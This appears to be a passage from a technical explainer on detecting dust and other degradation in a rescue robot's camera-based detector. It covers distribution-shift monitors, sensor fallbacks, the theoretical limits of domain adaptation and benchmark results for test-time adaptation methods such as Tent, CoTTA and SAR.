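D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here, z is the neurons' new values, μ is their averages, and Σ is a table of how they vary together. Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image that gives the values 2 and 2 has a distance of about 2.1, while one that gives 2 and −2 has a distance of about 8.9, although neither value is very unusual by itself.

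Aher compared the health index with a distance score based on clean driving images. The distance score gave a lead of 0.19, less than half that of the index. YOLOv8's average confidence followed its accuracy closely but fell too late to give any warning. The comparison between the index and the distance score favours the index, because its network was trained on the same twelve kinds of damage used in the test, while none of them were used to build the distance score. Dust would be new to both, so the distance score might do relatively better on dust.

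The score can be high even when the lens is clean and the image is readable, because the inside of a collapsed building may look very unlike the training photographs. A uniformly dusty image could get a low score if its neuron values resemble those of a plain wall. If the monitor uses the detector's own neurons, updating the detector in the field changes their values, and the averages recorded from the source model no longer apply. Engineers can avoid this by calculating the score with a separate frozen network.

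### A test that predicts which image is newer

One strange image may be a coincidence, so sequential tests collect evidence from many. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, based theirs on a simple observation. If conditions have not changed, no network can tell which of two images is newer more than half the time. Their data come in episodes, such as separate trips by an aircraft along a runway, and the test works as follows:

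1. Engineers set aside some images from past episodes. They use the others to train a small network to predict which of two images is more recent.
2. After each new episode, the program picks one of its images at random, pairs it with one that was set aside, and runs the network on the pair.
3. It updates a score M, which starts at 1. A correct prediction multiplies M by about 1.46, and a wrong one multiplies it by about 0.54.
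4. If M reaches 100, the program raises an alarm. Otherwise it adds the new image to the training data, trains the network a little more and waits for the next episode.

After n predictions, S of them correct, the score is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

Without a shift, correct and wrong predictions are equally likely, and the average of the two multipliers is 1. The expected value of M therefore stays the same from one step to the next, which makes M a martingale. Doob's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 ever reaches 100 to 1 in 100. The probability of any false alarm during the whole deployment is therefore at most 1%, however long the deployment lasts and however poor the network is.

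The guarantee doesn't cover missed shifts. It takes 13 correct predictions in a row to push M past 100. A mistake lowers M more than a correct prediction raises it, so M tends to grow only if the network is right more than about 62% of the time, and a slight shift could go unnoticed indefinitely.

Luo and colleagues tested the method in a flight simulator, where a vision model kept a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. The training images came from mornings and afternoons, and the test images from evenings as the light faded. The method detected this shift in all 100 trials, after 14.45 episodes on average. An older martingale method took 161.18 episodes and missed the shift 34 times. A version of the martingale method that used features from a pretrained network took 37.44 episodes and missed the shift once. In 300 trials without a shift, the new method raised two false alarms (0.67%).

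They also ran it on a real robot that floats on a smooth granite table and uses a camera to steer towards a docking target. After every episode, they covered a little more of the target with a white strip. The alarm went off at episode 21, and the robot first failed to reach the target at episode 30.

This test works on the wrong timescale for the rescue robot. Frames from one mission are not independent episodes, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Driving into a new room would also make recent images easy to recognise as recent. Luo and colleagues did not design the test to trigger safety actions during an episode. It is better suited to slow changes between missions, such as a lens that gets more scratched each time, and for fleets in which each robot supplies one episode.

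### Checking one sensor against another

Peynot and colleagues' rule for finding dust, a large difference between laser and radar distances, is a cross-sensor check. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) describe several others in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*. One uses LiDAR to locate the road and compares the result with a camera model's answer. Another uses two side-by-side cameras and checks whether objects found in one camera's view also appear in the other's. A related check flags an object that disappears from one frame to the next.

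*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on a ground robot in tunnels, in clear air and in dense artificial smoke. The robot normally tracked its position with LiDAR and could switch to radar. For each LiDAR scan, the monitor calculated twelve numbers. Six described how many points the scan contained and how densely they clustered. One was the distance between the LiDAR and radar estimates of the robot's position. The others included the brightness of the returns and the age of the scan.

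Mukherjee and colleagues fed these numbers into an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it only on clear-air data, so its reconstruction error rises when the LiDAR behaves abnormally. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the training data exceeded it. At about five scans a second, that rate would produce roughly 60 false alarms in 20 minutes of clear air, so the monitor averages the error over the last 50 scans, or about ten seconds. The autoencoder runs only when a new scan arrives, so a separate rule raises an alarm if the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old.

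In one smoky run, the robot switched to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the LiDAR data went stale. The LiDAR position estimate then drifted by kilometres. No unnecessary switch occurred in clear air. The robot detected the problem mostly from the LiDAR's own data, and comparing the two sensors contributed surprisingly little. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the LiDAR–radar distance, the switch came only 0.27 seconds later, compared with 47 seconds later when they removed the six numbers about the scan's points. The tunnels had no independent record of the robot's true path, so the experiment could measure agreement with radar but not accuracy.

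On the rescue robot, the thermal camera could check the colour detector. If it shows a warm, human-sized shape where the detector finds nobody, that is a good reason to look again. If neither finds anyone, that is weaker evidence that the room is empty, because neither camera can see a person under rubble, and a collapse that coats both lenses may cause both to miss someone.

### Why a shift is not the same as harm

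A monitor can correctly detect that the images have changed even when the robot is in no danger. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge unfamiliar data by their effect on the whole robot. A collision is unlikely if their delivery drone fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar species, but failing to detect a nearby tree could destroy the drone. A score based only on the image or only on the detector cannot distinguish these cases, because the danger depends on where the drone is and where it is going.

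They also point out that a controller may tolerate an occasional missed object, but a change in lighting can cause the same miss in frame after frame. The number of consecutive misses that leads to a failure depends on the robot's speed and stopping distance. Delays in the monitor also matter. At its top speed, Athena would travel 15 metres in the ten seconds over which Mukherjee and colleagues average their error.

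In Aher's results for lens occlusion, the health index fell quickly as the occlusion grew, but its correlation with the detector's accuracy was only 0.25, because accuracy depended on whether the blobs covered a labelled object. In the collapsed building, dust over the top third of the image may mostly hide ceilings, while the same amount over the bottom third could hide people lying on the floor, and both could give the same index.

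Some monitors therefore try to measure errors instead of changes in the input. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tests for a change in the distribution of a model's errors while controlling the rate of false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks an estimate of the model's average error since deployment began. That average changes slowly after sudden damage. If dust reached the camera after 20 clean minutes and raised the share of people a detector missed from 10% to 90%, an alarm set at an average of 20% would sound almost three minutes later, even with perfect estimates.

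Engineers can also train a second network on examples of the detector's successes and failures. Rahman and colleagues describe networks that predict how accurate a detector is on the current images. This method comes closest to measuring harm to the detector's performance, but it needs labelled failures, and the rescue robot's engineers have none from dusty buildings.

### Working out what is wrong

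The right response depends on whether the dust is on the lens or in the air, and on how much of the view it blocks. Turning the robot on the spot helps to tell lens dust from airborne dust, because a smudge stays in the same place in the image as the scene moves. Most single-image monitors don't use this clue, and Aher suggests using sequences of frames to distinguish lasting dirt from a brief obstruction. Athena's second wide-angle camera can also help, since a cloud around the robot should affect the cameras at both ends, whereas a smudge affects only one unless the collapse has dirtied both lenses. A dirt map then gives the size and position of the blocked area.

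| Diagnosis | First response | If that is not enough | Could an update help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin dust on the lens | Wipe the lens if possible, or turn to use its cleaner parts | Use the thermal camera | Yes, where edges still show through |
| Opaque dust on part of the lens | Turn so that the clean part covers the scene | Use the thermal camera and ask someone to wipe the lens | Not in the blocked part |
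| Opaque dust on the whole lens | Stop, or retreat using other sensors | Call the operator and have someone wipe the lens | No |
| Thin dust in the air | Slow down and move closer | Wait for the dust to settle | Possibly, but the dust may clear first |
| Dense dust in the air | Use radar to navigate and the thermal camera to search | Stop or back out | No |

### Getting a better image

Wiping the lens removes the dirt or water that degrades the image, so it is the first response to try whenever it is practical. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reviews alternatives to wiping for car cameras. One ultrasonic cleaner shakes drops off the glass, but it needs its own power supply and control boards and cleans only one camera. Repellent sprays are temporary. These products are designed for rain and may work less well against dry dust.

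Moving the camera requires no extra hardware. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Active Visual Perception*, review systems that choose their movements partly for what the next image will reveal. If a camera covers 120 degrees and dirt blocks the right-hand 40, turning 40 degrees to the right brings the whole hidden area into the clean part of the image. If the dirt covers the top third, the robot would have to tilt instead. Li and colleagues warn that the most useful viewpoint may be unsafe or impossible to reach, which is likely among rubble.

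In a thin cloud, the robot can move closer to what it is viewing to regain contrast. Driving slowly shortens the stopping distance and gives the detector more frames of each place, but the extra frames add little if a smudge stays on the lens, because it blocks the same part of every frame.

### Switching to other sensors

*FIRE-LIVWO* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot in real coal-mine tunnels filled with smoke and dust. The robot tracked its position with LiDAR, a camera, radar, motion sensors and wheel rotation. A monitor estimated the average share of light from the scene that reached the camera. The estimate was 0.88 in clear air and 0.02 in the densest smoke. When it fell below 0.4, the robot gave the camera less weight and relied more on radar. The robot went back to using the camera normally once the estimate recovered to 0.66.

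The robot reached the end of the route with an average position error of 5.7 metres. Two systems that had neither radar nor a check on image quality failed soon after entering the smoke. Radar alone had an average error of 45 metres, so the benefit came from combining the sensors and changing their weights. The image-quality check is designed for haze in the air. It looks for dark pixels, which haze lightens, so an opaque dark smudge on the lens could pass as clear air.

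When smoke or dust disables both the camera and the LiDAR, *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (2026) estimates the robot's movement with a network that uses only motion sensors. A legged robot used this system in a run through 13 kinds of degradation. Systems like this help a robot track its position but do not find people, so the rescue robot would still depend on its thermal camera for the search.

### Slowing, stopping and calling the operator

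A robot still has to act when its monitor reports that the vision model is unreliable. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first, but requires the planner to always keep a workable fallback ready. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot follows the fallback it planned one step earlier, when its perception still seemed reliable, and then switches to a recovery routine. The paper proves that the robot stays within its safety limits if, at the start, a safe plan exists and the monitor has not raised an alarm. In practice, this protection depends on the monitor detecting the failure in time.

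Stopping can also be unsafe. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that responds to a perception failure by landing on a busy road. A robot that stops in a burning warehouse may be destroyed, and one that stops in a narrow passage may block the rescuers behind it. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a safe stop does not complete the task, and that the failure of a shared sensor can disable both the monitor and the fallback. If the rescue robot's escape plan relies on LiDAR, thick dust could make the robot misread the route when it needs to leave.

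The operator can interpret some of the images for the robot, since human experts read the degraded images in Fire360 far better than GPT-4o did. The operator can also compare the thermal and rear cameras and ask a firefighter to wipe the lens. This requires a working radio link and an operator who isn't occupied with another robot.

Updating the model makes most sense when the dust will last, some detail still shows through, and nobody can clean the lens soon. In the imagined mission, no detail shows through the opaque patch. The clean two thirds of the image still resemble the training photographs, and an update based on the whole image could damage a detector that works there. A ceiling collapse would probably also leave a thin film of dust over the rest of the lens, which would be a better reason to update.

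## What a robot can learn from images nobody has labelled

An update could help the detector find people through the thin film of dust, where the images still contain some evidence of them. But the robot has no labels for its dusty images, so it may be unable to determine which changes to the weights improve detection.

### Lost evidence and weakened evidence

An ideal detector would give the likeliest answer for every image. It would still make mistakes on ambiguous images, and its error rate is the lowest achievable error:

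E* = average over images x of (1 − max P(y|x))

Here P(y|x) is the probability of answer y given everything visible in x, and max takes the probability of the most likely answer. An update can bring a model's error closer to E* but never below it, because changing the weights doesn't change the image.

Where opaque dust hides part of the scene, the image looks the same whether or not a person is there. If a person is in the hidden area in 10% of frames, "nobody" is always the most likely answer. The lowest possible error rate, E*, is then 10%, and even the ideal detector misses every person there. An update could make the detector report a person there in every frame, but 90% of those reports would be false.

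Updating the detector helps most when a film of dust on the camera is thick enough to make the old threshold fail but thin enough to keep the contrast between a person and the background well above the camera's noise. Suppose a person appears in half the images and is 40 grey levels brighter than the wall, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The detector reports a person when the difference exceeds 20. If the film lets through a quarter of the light, the difference falls to 10, and the detector misses almost everyone unless it is updated. Lowering the threshold to 5 reduces the error to 0.6%. If the film lets through only 5% of the light, the difference is 2, and even the best threshold gives the wrong answer 31% of the time.

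### Two worlds with the same images

The right threshold is easy to find in that example because the brightness of a person behind the film is known. In the field, the robot would have to work out that brightness from its images.

Suppose the robot records 100 dusty frames, and 40 of them show a dim shape. In world A the shape is a person, and in world B it is rubble. The images are identical in both worlds, and so are the source model and its training data. An update program that uses nothing else will produce the same model in both. If that model detects a person in k of the 40 frames, it makes 40 − k errors in world A and k errors in world B. These add up to 40, so the model makes at least 20 errors in one of the worlds. Recording more frames doesn't lower this minimum error rate. If 4,000 of 10,000 frames show the shape, the model makes at least 2,000 errors in one of the worlds.

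Pseudo-labels can hide the problem. If the source model slightly favours rubble, it will label all 40 shapes as rubble and train on those labels. Its confidence will rise by the same amount in both worlds, even though all 40 labels are wrong in world A and none are wrong in world B.

Unlabelled images alone cannot show whether a robot should update its vision model or keep it frozen. Jhawar and Wang (2026) prove this in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* and give an example in which two worlds produce the same distribution of inputs. In one, the frozen model has an error of 56.25% and the updated model 25%. In the other, the frozen model has an error of 21% and the updated model 52.75%. If the worlds are equally likely, any program that chooses between the models from the inputs alone will choose wrongly at least half the time on average. This limit applies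 to the choice to freeze as much as the choice to update, so it isn't evidence that freezing is safer.

Rescuers might reasonably want the robot to report all 40 shapes, because missing a survivor is worse than raising a false alarm. That decision depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the images don't show. Knowing what is likely can also help. If nine in ten such shapes are rubble, a robot that always answers "rubble" will make 4 errors in 40 on average. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) take this approach in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, averaging over possible worlds according to their probability instead of preparing for the worst one. The result depends on the probabilities being right, and the rescue robot's engineers have no figures for how often a dim shape in a dusty ruin is a person.

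### A bound on the error in new conditions

Domain adaptation is the study of models trained on labelled data from one setting, the source, and used in another, the target. Its best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for the limited number of samples, it is

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The quantity d measures how much the clean and dusty images differ for a given family of models. Two models in the family may disagree with each other at different rates on clean and dusty images, and ½d is the largest gap between those rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, clean plus dusty, that a single model in the family can achieve. If the error on clean images is 5%, ½d is 30% and λ is 8%, the error on dusty images is at most their sum, 43%.

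The robot can measure the source error on the held-out set and estimate d from unlabelled images, but it needs labelled dusty images to measure λ. Under opaque dust, λ may be high, because it can't be lower than the lowest error any model could achieve on the dusty images. Under a thin film, λ may be fairly low, since Uřičář and colleagues' network lost little accuracy on clean images after it was trained on dirty ones.

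The more serious difficulty is the size of d. If a model in the family can tell every dusty image from every clean one, ½d reaches its maximum of 100% and the bound is useless. The dirt detectors described earlier show that visible dirt makes the two kinds of image easy to tell apart. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) say in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that such bounds are usually vacuous in practice.

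A large difference between images doesn't always make adaptation hard, either. Dong and colleagues give an example in which a straight line through the centre of a circle divides the points on the circle into two classes. With labels for one quarter of the circle, a learner can work out every label in the opposite quarter, but even the best learner has an average error of 12.5% on a neighbouring quarter, which is closer.

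### When no learning method can succeed

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions: covariate shift, a small d and a small λ. A small d and a small λ together are enough for learning to succeed, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. Under those weaker assumptions, for any learning method and any amount of source labels and unlabelled target data, there is a case in which the method has at least a 50% chance of getting half or more of its answers wrong.

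One construction places training examples, all labelled 0, at odd positions on a line and unlabelled target examples at the even positions between them. A model that divides the line at a single point can barely separate the two sets, so d is small. Covariate shift also holds, because no position appears in both sets and so none can have two different labels. Yet the true labels at the even positions could be all 0 or all 1. The learner sees the same data either way, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%.

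A camera almost never records exactly the same pixel values twice, so the rule that identical images have identical answers is little help with a new dusty image. The engineers also need a reason to think that a dusty image and its clean counterpart should get the same answer. They often have one when the dust is thin, but not when it is opaque.

Using the target images can also make a good model worse. Ben-David and colleagues tested reweighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. In one version of their example, training examples are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and labelled 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The model must answer 1 below a single cutoff and 0 above it. All the new data lie above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the cutoff at 0.7 and gets every new example wrong, while reweighting moves it to 1 and gets them all right. If the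 true labels of the new examples are 0 instead, the learner still receives the same data, but ordinary training gets every new example right and reweighting gets them all wrong.

Reweighting also needs training images that resemble the new ones. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) says that it can't be applied when the training data don't cover the new data, as is typical with high-dimensional data such as images. If a detector was trained only on clear photographs, its training set has no dusty images to reweight.

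Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that learning can require enormous samples even when the source and target are very similar and a simple model makes no errors on the target. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the total number of labelled and unlabelled examples must be at least

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

where N is the number of possible inputs, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For an image of only 8 by 8 black or white pixels, N is 2⁶⁴. With ε and δ both at 5%, the minimum is about 3.8 billion images. This is a worst case, and real images have far more structure. Ben-David and Urner also show that unlabelled target images can make up most of the sample in some settings, so such images can provably help. The survey adds that a single labelled target example would be enough to find the right model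 in the example behind the formula.

### Guarantees under other assumptions

Rosenfeld and Garg get a more useful bound by training a second model, called a critic. The critic learns to agree with the original model on clean images and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. If a simple critic can do both, the original model could be making many errors on the new images. The bound is

target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on new images − disagreement on clean images) + sampling allowance

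Suppose the source error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with the model on 33% of dusty images and 3% of clean ones. The bound is 35% plus the allowance. With 10,000 clean images and 1,200 dusty ones, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 4.3 percentage points if the images are independent.

The assumption is that the true answers differ from the model's by no more than the critic's answers do, measured in the same way. It held in almost all of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests on standard image datasets, even when accuracy fell by 70%. In the two-world example, if the model called all 40 shapes rubble, the critic could call them all people. The bound would then be at least 40%, which covers world A but is far too pessimistic for world B.

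Dust could violate the assumption by making an occupied room look like an empty one. The critic uses the original model's internal features. If a person behind dust produces the same features as a clean, blank wall, the critic cannot disagree about the dusty image without also disagreeing about the wall. The bound could then stay low while the detector missed people.

The usual objectives for training the critic can also fail to find the largest disagreement, which makes the bound too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*. Their replacement objective found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

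Another guarantee applies when conditions change gradually. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) used school portraits taken between 1905 and 1973. A model trained on the oldest photographs to classify the students' gender was 75% accurate on the newest. Retraining the model on pseudo-labels for the newest photographs raised its accuracy to 77%, while retraining it with pseudo-labels on each period in turn, from oldest to newest, raised it to 84%. The gradual approach probably worked better because each step was small enough for most pseudo-labels to be right.

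The proof requires each change to be small relative to the gap between classes and the proportion of each class to stay the same. A film thickening slowly on the lens could meet the first condition, but a ceiling collapse could not. Moving from an empty corridor into an occupied room breaks the second. Even when both conditions hold, the bound on the model's loss, a measure of its errors, more than doubles at each step, so a loss of 1% could exceed 32% after five steps. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) proves a much better bound under weaker assumptions, but it still requires gradual change.

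### How many frames an update needs

Updates based on only a few images are noisy. Jhawar and Wang study a simple model in which two classes centre on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff between them is 0. Dust shifts every value by the same amount, and the update moves the cutoff to the average value of n new images. This works better than keeping the cutoff at 0 only if the shift is larger than about √5/√n, which is about 0.56 for 16 images and 0.22 for 100. A robot with few images should therefore not update its model unless the shift is large.

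The average can also move because more people are in view. The best cutoff then moves in the opposite direction, and the update makes the detector worse. The robot cannot distinguish this from dust using the average alone, although the full spread of values might reveal the difference.

Video frames provide less information than the same number of independent images. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much less in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, using a standard model in which correlation fades over time. If the upper limit on the dependence between batches falls by three quarters with each step, 16 frames can provide as little information as about three independent ones.

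Recovery time after a shift also depends on how well the training signal, which is computed without labels, matches the changes that would reduce the true error. Halving the match roughly quadruples the time. In one simulation, recovery took 19 steps with a match of 0.20 and 77 steps with a match of 0.10. If the signal is too misleading, the model may never recover.

Zhou and colleagues also used artificially degraded photographs to test entropy minimisation, which trains a model to be more confident in its predictions. The method raised average accuracy by 14.66% when the images came in mixed order. When similar images arrived together in long runs, training moved the model in the wrong direction and accuracy fell by 12.65%. A robot that spends several minutes in one room records long runs of similar images. Zhou and colleagues conclude that better algorithms alone can do little more and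 that further progress needs stronger feedback or additional assumptions.

### Evidence from outside the image

The two-world argument no longer applies if the robot has evidence that differs between the worlds. If the worlds are equally likely, Jhawar and Wang's formula puts the chance of a wrong choice at no less than (1 − TV)/2. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the evidence looks the same in both worlds to 1 when no observation could occur in both. Colour images that are identical in both worlds have a TV of 0, so the minimum chance of error is 50%. If a thermal camera registers 90% of people as warm but only 10% of rubble, TV is 0.8 and the minimum falls to 10%. Repeated readings of one warm pipe would add little, because the camera would probably make the same mistake each time.

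| Source of evidence | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Whether the shape is warm | Whether a warm shape is a person or a hot pipe, or whether someone lies under rubble |
| LiDAR or depth camera | The shape's size and distance, if dust doesn't scatter the beams | Whether a person-sized object is a person |
| Physical contact | Whether the ground is firm or an object is rigid | What lies out of reach, or what the robot cannot safely touch |
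| Consistency over time | Whether the shape moves, or matches something seen before the collapse | Whether a motionless shape is an unconscious person or rubble |
| Cleaner part of the lens | What the same object looks like with less dust in the way | What never enters the cleaner part, or what the detector also misreads there |
| Human answer | What the object is, if someone can see it clearly | What is hidden from that person too |

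A robot could turn to get labels for images taken through a dusty lens. If its detector recognises a person through a cleaner part of the lens, and the robot then turns until the same person is behind thicker dust, the earlier detection can serve as a label for the dustier image. The method needs accurate tracking and at least one person in view.

The order of the frames can help in choosing an update method. Jhawar and Wang compared a frozen model with four update methods on DomainNet-126, an image dataset with several visual styles, using the same images in mixed order and in correlated runs. The best of the five options differed between the two orders in 33 of 36 pairs. A program that ignored order chose the best option 45.6% of the time, compared with 93.3% for one that used eleven measurements of how the source model's outputs changed over time. In another experiment with randomised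 streams, using order gave no advantage. A robot also can't tell from frame order whether a particular dim shape is a person.

A human answer is the most direct substitute for the missing label. In the two-world example, an operator with only the same 40 dim images could not settle the question either, but a firefighter standing beside the shape could. If all 40 frames show the same object, one answer labels them all. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also studied how to combine a few target labels with many source labels, by training the model to minimise

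α × (error on target labels) + (1 − α) × (error on source labels)

Setting α to 1 would train the detector only on the operator's 60 dusty images, and setting it to 0 would ignore them. The best value depends on how many labels there are and how much the dusty images differ from the other training images. In Ben-David and colleagues' experiments on classifying the sentiment of text, intermediate values worked better than using either set alone or weighting every example equally. The calculation assumes that examples are independent, but 60 labelled frames of one person would improve the detector much less than 60 frames of different people.

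## Benchmark experiments on updating a model from unlabelled images

Most research on field updates uses no human labels. On standard benchmarks, updating a model on unlabelled images often improves its accuracy a great deal, but it can also leave the model far less accurate than it would have been without the update.

The usual benchmarks are photographs that researchers have damaged with software. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-C has larger ones in 1,000 classes. All three use the same 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog, frost and JPEG compression, but not dust. Researchers normally test at the highest of five severities. The model classifies a batch of images, and an update program adjusts it before the next batch. Researchers use the labels only to score the answers. Maharana and colleagues report that, without updates,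 standard networks misclassify 43.5% of CIFAR-10-C images and 82.0% of ImageNet-C images.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

The simplest update leaves every weight alone. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals to a standard range. For a signal x, the layer outputs

y = γ·(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation over the training images, and γ and β are weights. The update replaces μ and σ with the values from the current batch.

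Suppose a signal has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on clean images, and a person raises it to 18. With γ at 1 and β at 0, the layer outputs 2 for the person. A thin film of dust then turns every value x into x/4 + 5, so the mean becomes 7.5, the standard deviation 1 and the person's value 9.5. If the layer still uses the clean-image mean and standard deviation, its output for the person drops to about −0.1, roughly what ordinary background gives in a clean image. Updating both statistics to their new values restores the output to 2.

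In Maharana and colleagues' comparison, this update alone reduced the error to 20.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 65.2% on ImageNet-C. The update works badly when the batch is unrepresentative. If a person filled most of every frame, the batch mean would be close to 9.5 and the output for the person close to 0. Some methods therefore blend the old and new statistics, giving the new ones a weight of n/(N + n), where n is the number of new images and N is a constant. If N is 16, the first 16 images move the mean halfway to its new value. Engineers have to choose N without any labelled dusty images.

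Transformers, the networks behind many recent vision models, normally use layer normalisation instead. It rescales each image separately and stores no averages to replace.

### Training the model to be more confident

Tent, a method from 2021, also recomputes the statistics but then trains γ and β, which make up less than 1% of a typical network's weights. Its objective is the entropy of the model's answer:

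H = −Σ p·ln p

The sum runs over the classes. Entropy is highest when the model gives every class the same probability, and zero when it is certain of one. After each batch, Tent takes one step that lowers the entropy:

θ ← θ − α·∂H/∂θ

θ stands for the trainable weights and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

With only two classes, rubble and person, the arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability of rubble and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) the logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Then dH/dp = −z and dp/dz = p(1 − p), so

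dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p)

At p = 0.7, z is 0.847 and the gradient is −0.178. A step of size 1 raises z to 1.025 and p to about 0.74, and ten such steps raise p to about 0.94. The calculation doesn't use the true label, so p rises by the same amount whether the object is rubble or a person. One step of ordinary training with a label would raise p to 0.76 if the object was rubble and lower it to 0.54 if it was a person.

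Tent can improve accuracy because it changes z only through γ and β, which are the same for every image. If most of the model's answers are right, making them more confident can adjust γ and β to the new conditions and correct some of the wrong answers too. If most are wrong, the same process spreads the errors. *AcTTA* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) reports an error of 18.5% for Tent on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 128 images, against 20.6% for recomputed statistics alone.

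### A slowly averaged teacher

CoTTA (2022) keeps two copies of the network. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, which serve as pseudo-labels, by minimising the cross-entropy:

L = −Σ p_teacher·ln p_student

The teacher then moves a thousandth of the way towards the student:

teacher ← 0.999 × teacher + 0.001 × student

When the source model has low confidence in an image, the teacher averages its predictions over several altered copies of that image. After each step, CoTTA also restores a random set of weights to their source values.

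The slow average keeps a single bad batch from changing the pseudo-labels much, but it also delays useful changes. After a lasting change in the student, the teacher needs about 690 updates to move halfway towards it. At one update a second, that takes eleven and a half minutes, more than half of the rescue robot's dusty stretch. Storing two networks also roughly doubles the memory needed. Maharana and colleagues warn that a rapid, severe shift can make the teacher wrong and that the student then reinforces those errors. On ImageNet-C, they list an error of 56.2% for CoTTA and 62.5% for Tent.

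### Leaving out unreliable images

SAR (2023) trains only on images whose entropy is below 40% of the maximum. With two classes, that means a confidence above about 92%, so SAR would skip the image in the example above. Confident mistakes still get through. To limit their effect, SAR calculates each step in an unusual way, which its developers describe again in a later paper, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*:

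1. The program calculates the gradient g of the entropy at the current weights θ.
2. It moves the weights temporarily to θ + ρ·g/‖g‖, a short distance in the direction that raises the entropy fastest. The distance ρ is 0.05.
3. It calculates the gradient there, returns to θ and applies that second gradient.

This steers the network towards weights where small changes barely affect the entropy, so one misleading image does less damage. SAR also restores the source weights if its running average of the entropy becomes abnormally low, because a collapsed model makes almost every prediction with near-total confidence.

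Computing the extra gradient adds little time because SAR skips most images. In one test, SAR trained on 12,710 of 50,000 images and took 115 seconds on a data-centre processor, compared with 110 seconds for Tent.

### Adding adjustable parts to a frozen network

The three researchers behind *AcTTA* had earlier tried leaving the original network untouched. In Kim, Han and Hwang (2025), *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation*, they add small layers beside the existing ones. Where the network produces a signal h, the next layer now receives

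h + α·B(h)

B is a small set of image filters, and α is a trainable number that scales their effect. Training can still minimise entropy, but each gradient step changes only B and α. With batches of four images on CIFAR-10-C, the error was 29.4% when the buffer layers were near the input and 64.6% when they were near the output. This is consistent with the damage, which changes brightness and texture more than the meaning of a scene.

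*AcTTA* makes the activation functions adjustable instead. An activation function is the fixed rule that a neuron applies to its input, and a common one passes positive values and blocks negative ones. If dust shifts a useful signal below zero, the neuron blocks it. *AcTTA* replaces the original function φ(x) with

g(x) = φ(x − c) + s·(x − c)

The number c moves the cut-off. The slope s changes smoothly between two trainable values, one for inputs well below the cut-off and one for inputs well above it. Both values and c start at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as before.

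The benefit depends on the network. Kim and colleagues added the adjustable functions to ROID, a method that repeatedly mixes the source weights back into the adapted ones. On ImageNet-C, the error fell from 64.4% to 55.9% in a network with group normalisation, which rescales each image separately. The error rose slightly, from 59.2% to 59.7%, in a similar network with batch normalisation.

### Errors that accumulate through pseudo-labels

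Tent's gains can turn into losses if the updates continue. In the *AcTTA* experiments, Kim and colleagues ran a network through all 15 kinds of damage in CIFAR-100-C without restoring the source weights between them. On the first kind, Gaussian noise, Tent's error was 40.3%, compared with 65.7% for the frozen network. On the last, JPEG compression, Tent's error was 57.3%, compared with 42.4% for the frozen network.

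Tent's average error over the whole sequence was 40.9%, better than the frozen network's 46.8%, but the average does not show that the update had become harmful. Recomputing the statistics alone gave 44.0% error on JPEG compression, so most of the damage came from training γ and β on the model's own predictions.

Maharana and colleagues report that Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C is 20.7% in a single round through the 15 kinds of damage, but can exceed 50% after ten rounds. CoTTA's error stays steady over the same ten rounds, which they attribute to randomly restoring source weights.

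### Collapse to a single answer

Tent updates a model to minimise the entropy of its predictions. A model that gives the same answer to every image with complete certainty has zero entropy, so it meets this objective perfectly but is useless. Niu and colleagues recorded a network approaching this state on ImageNet-C photographs with heavy noise. Its gradients grew sharply, then shrank almost to zero as it assigned nearly every image to one class. The same network adapted to moderate noise without collapsing.

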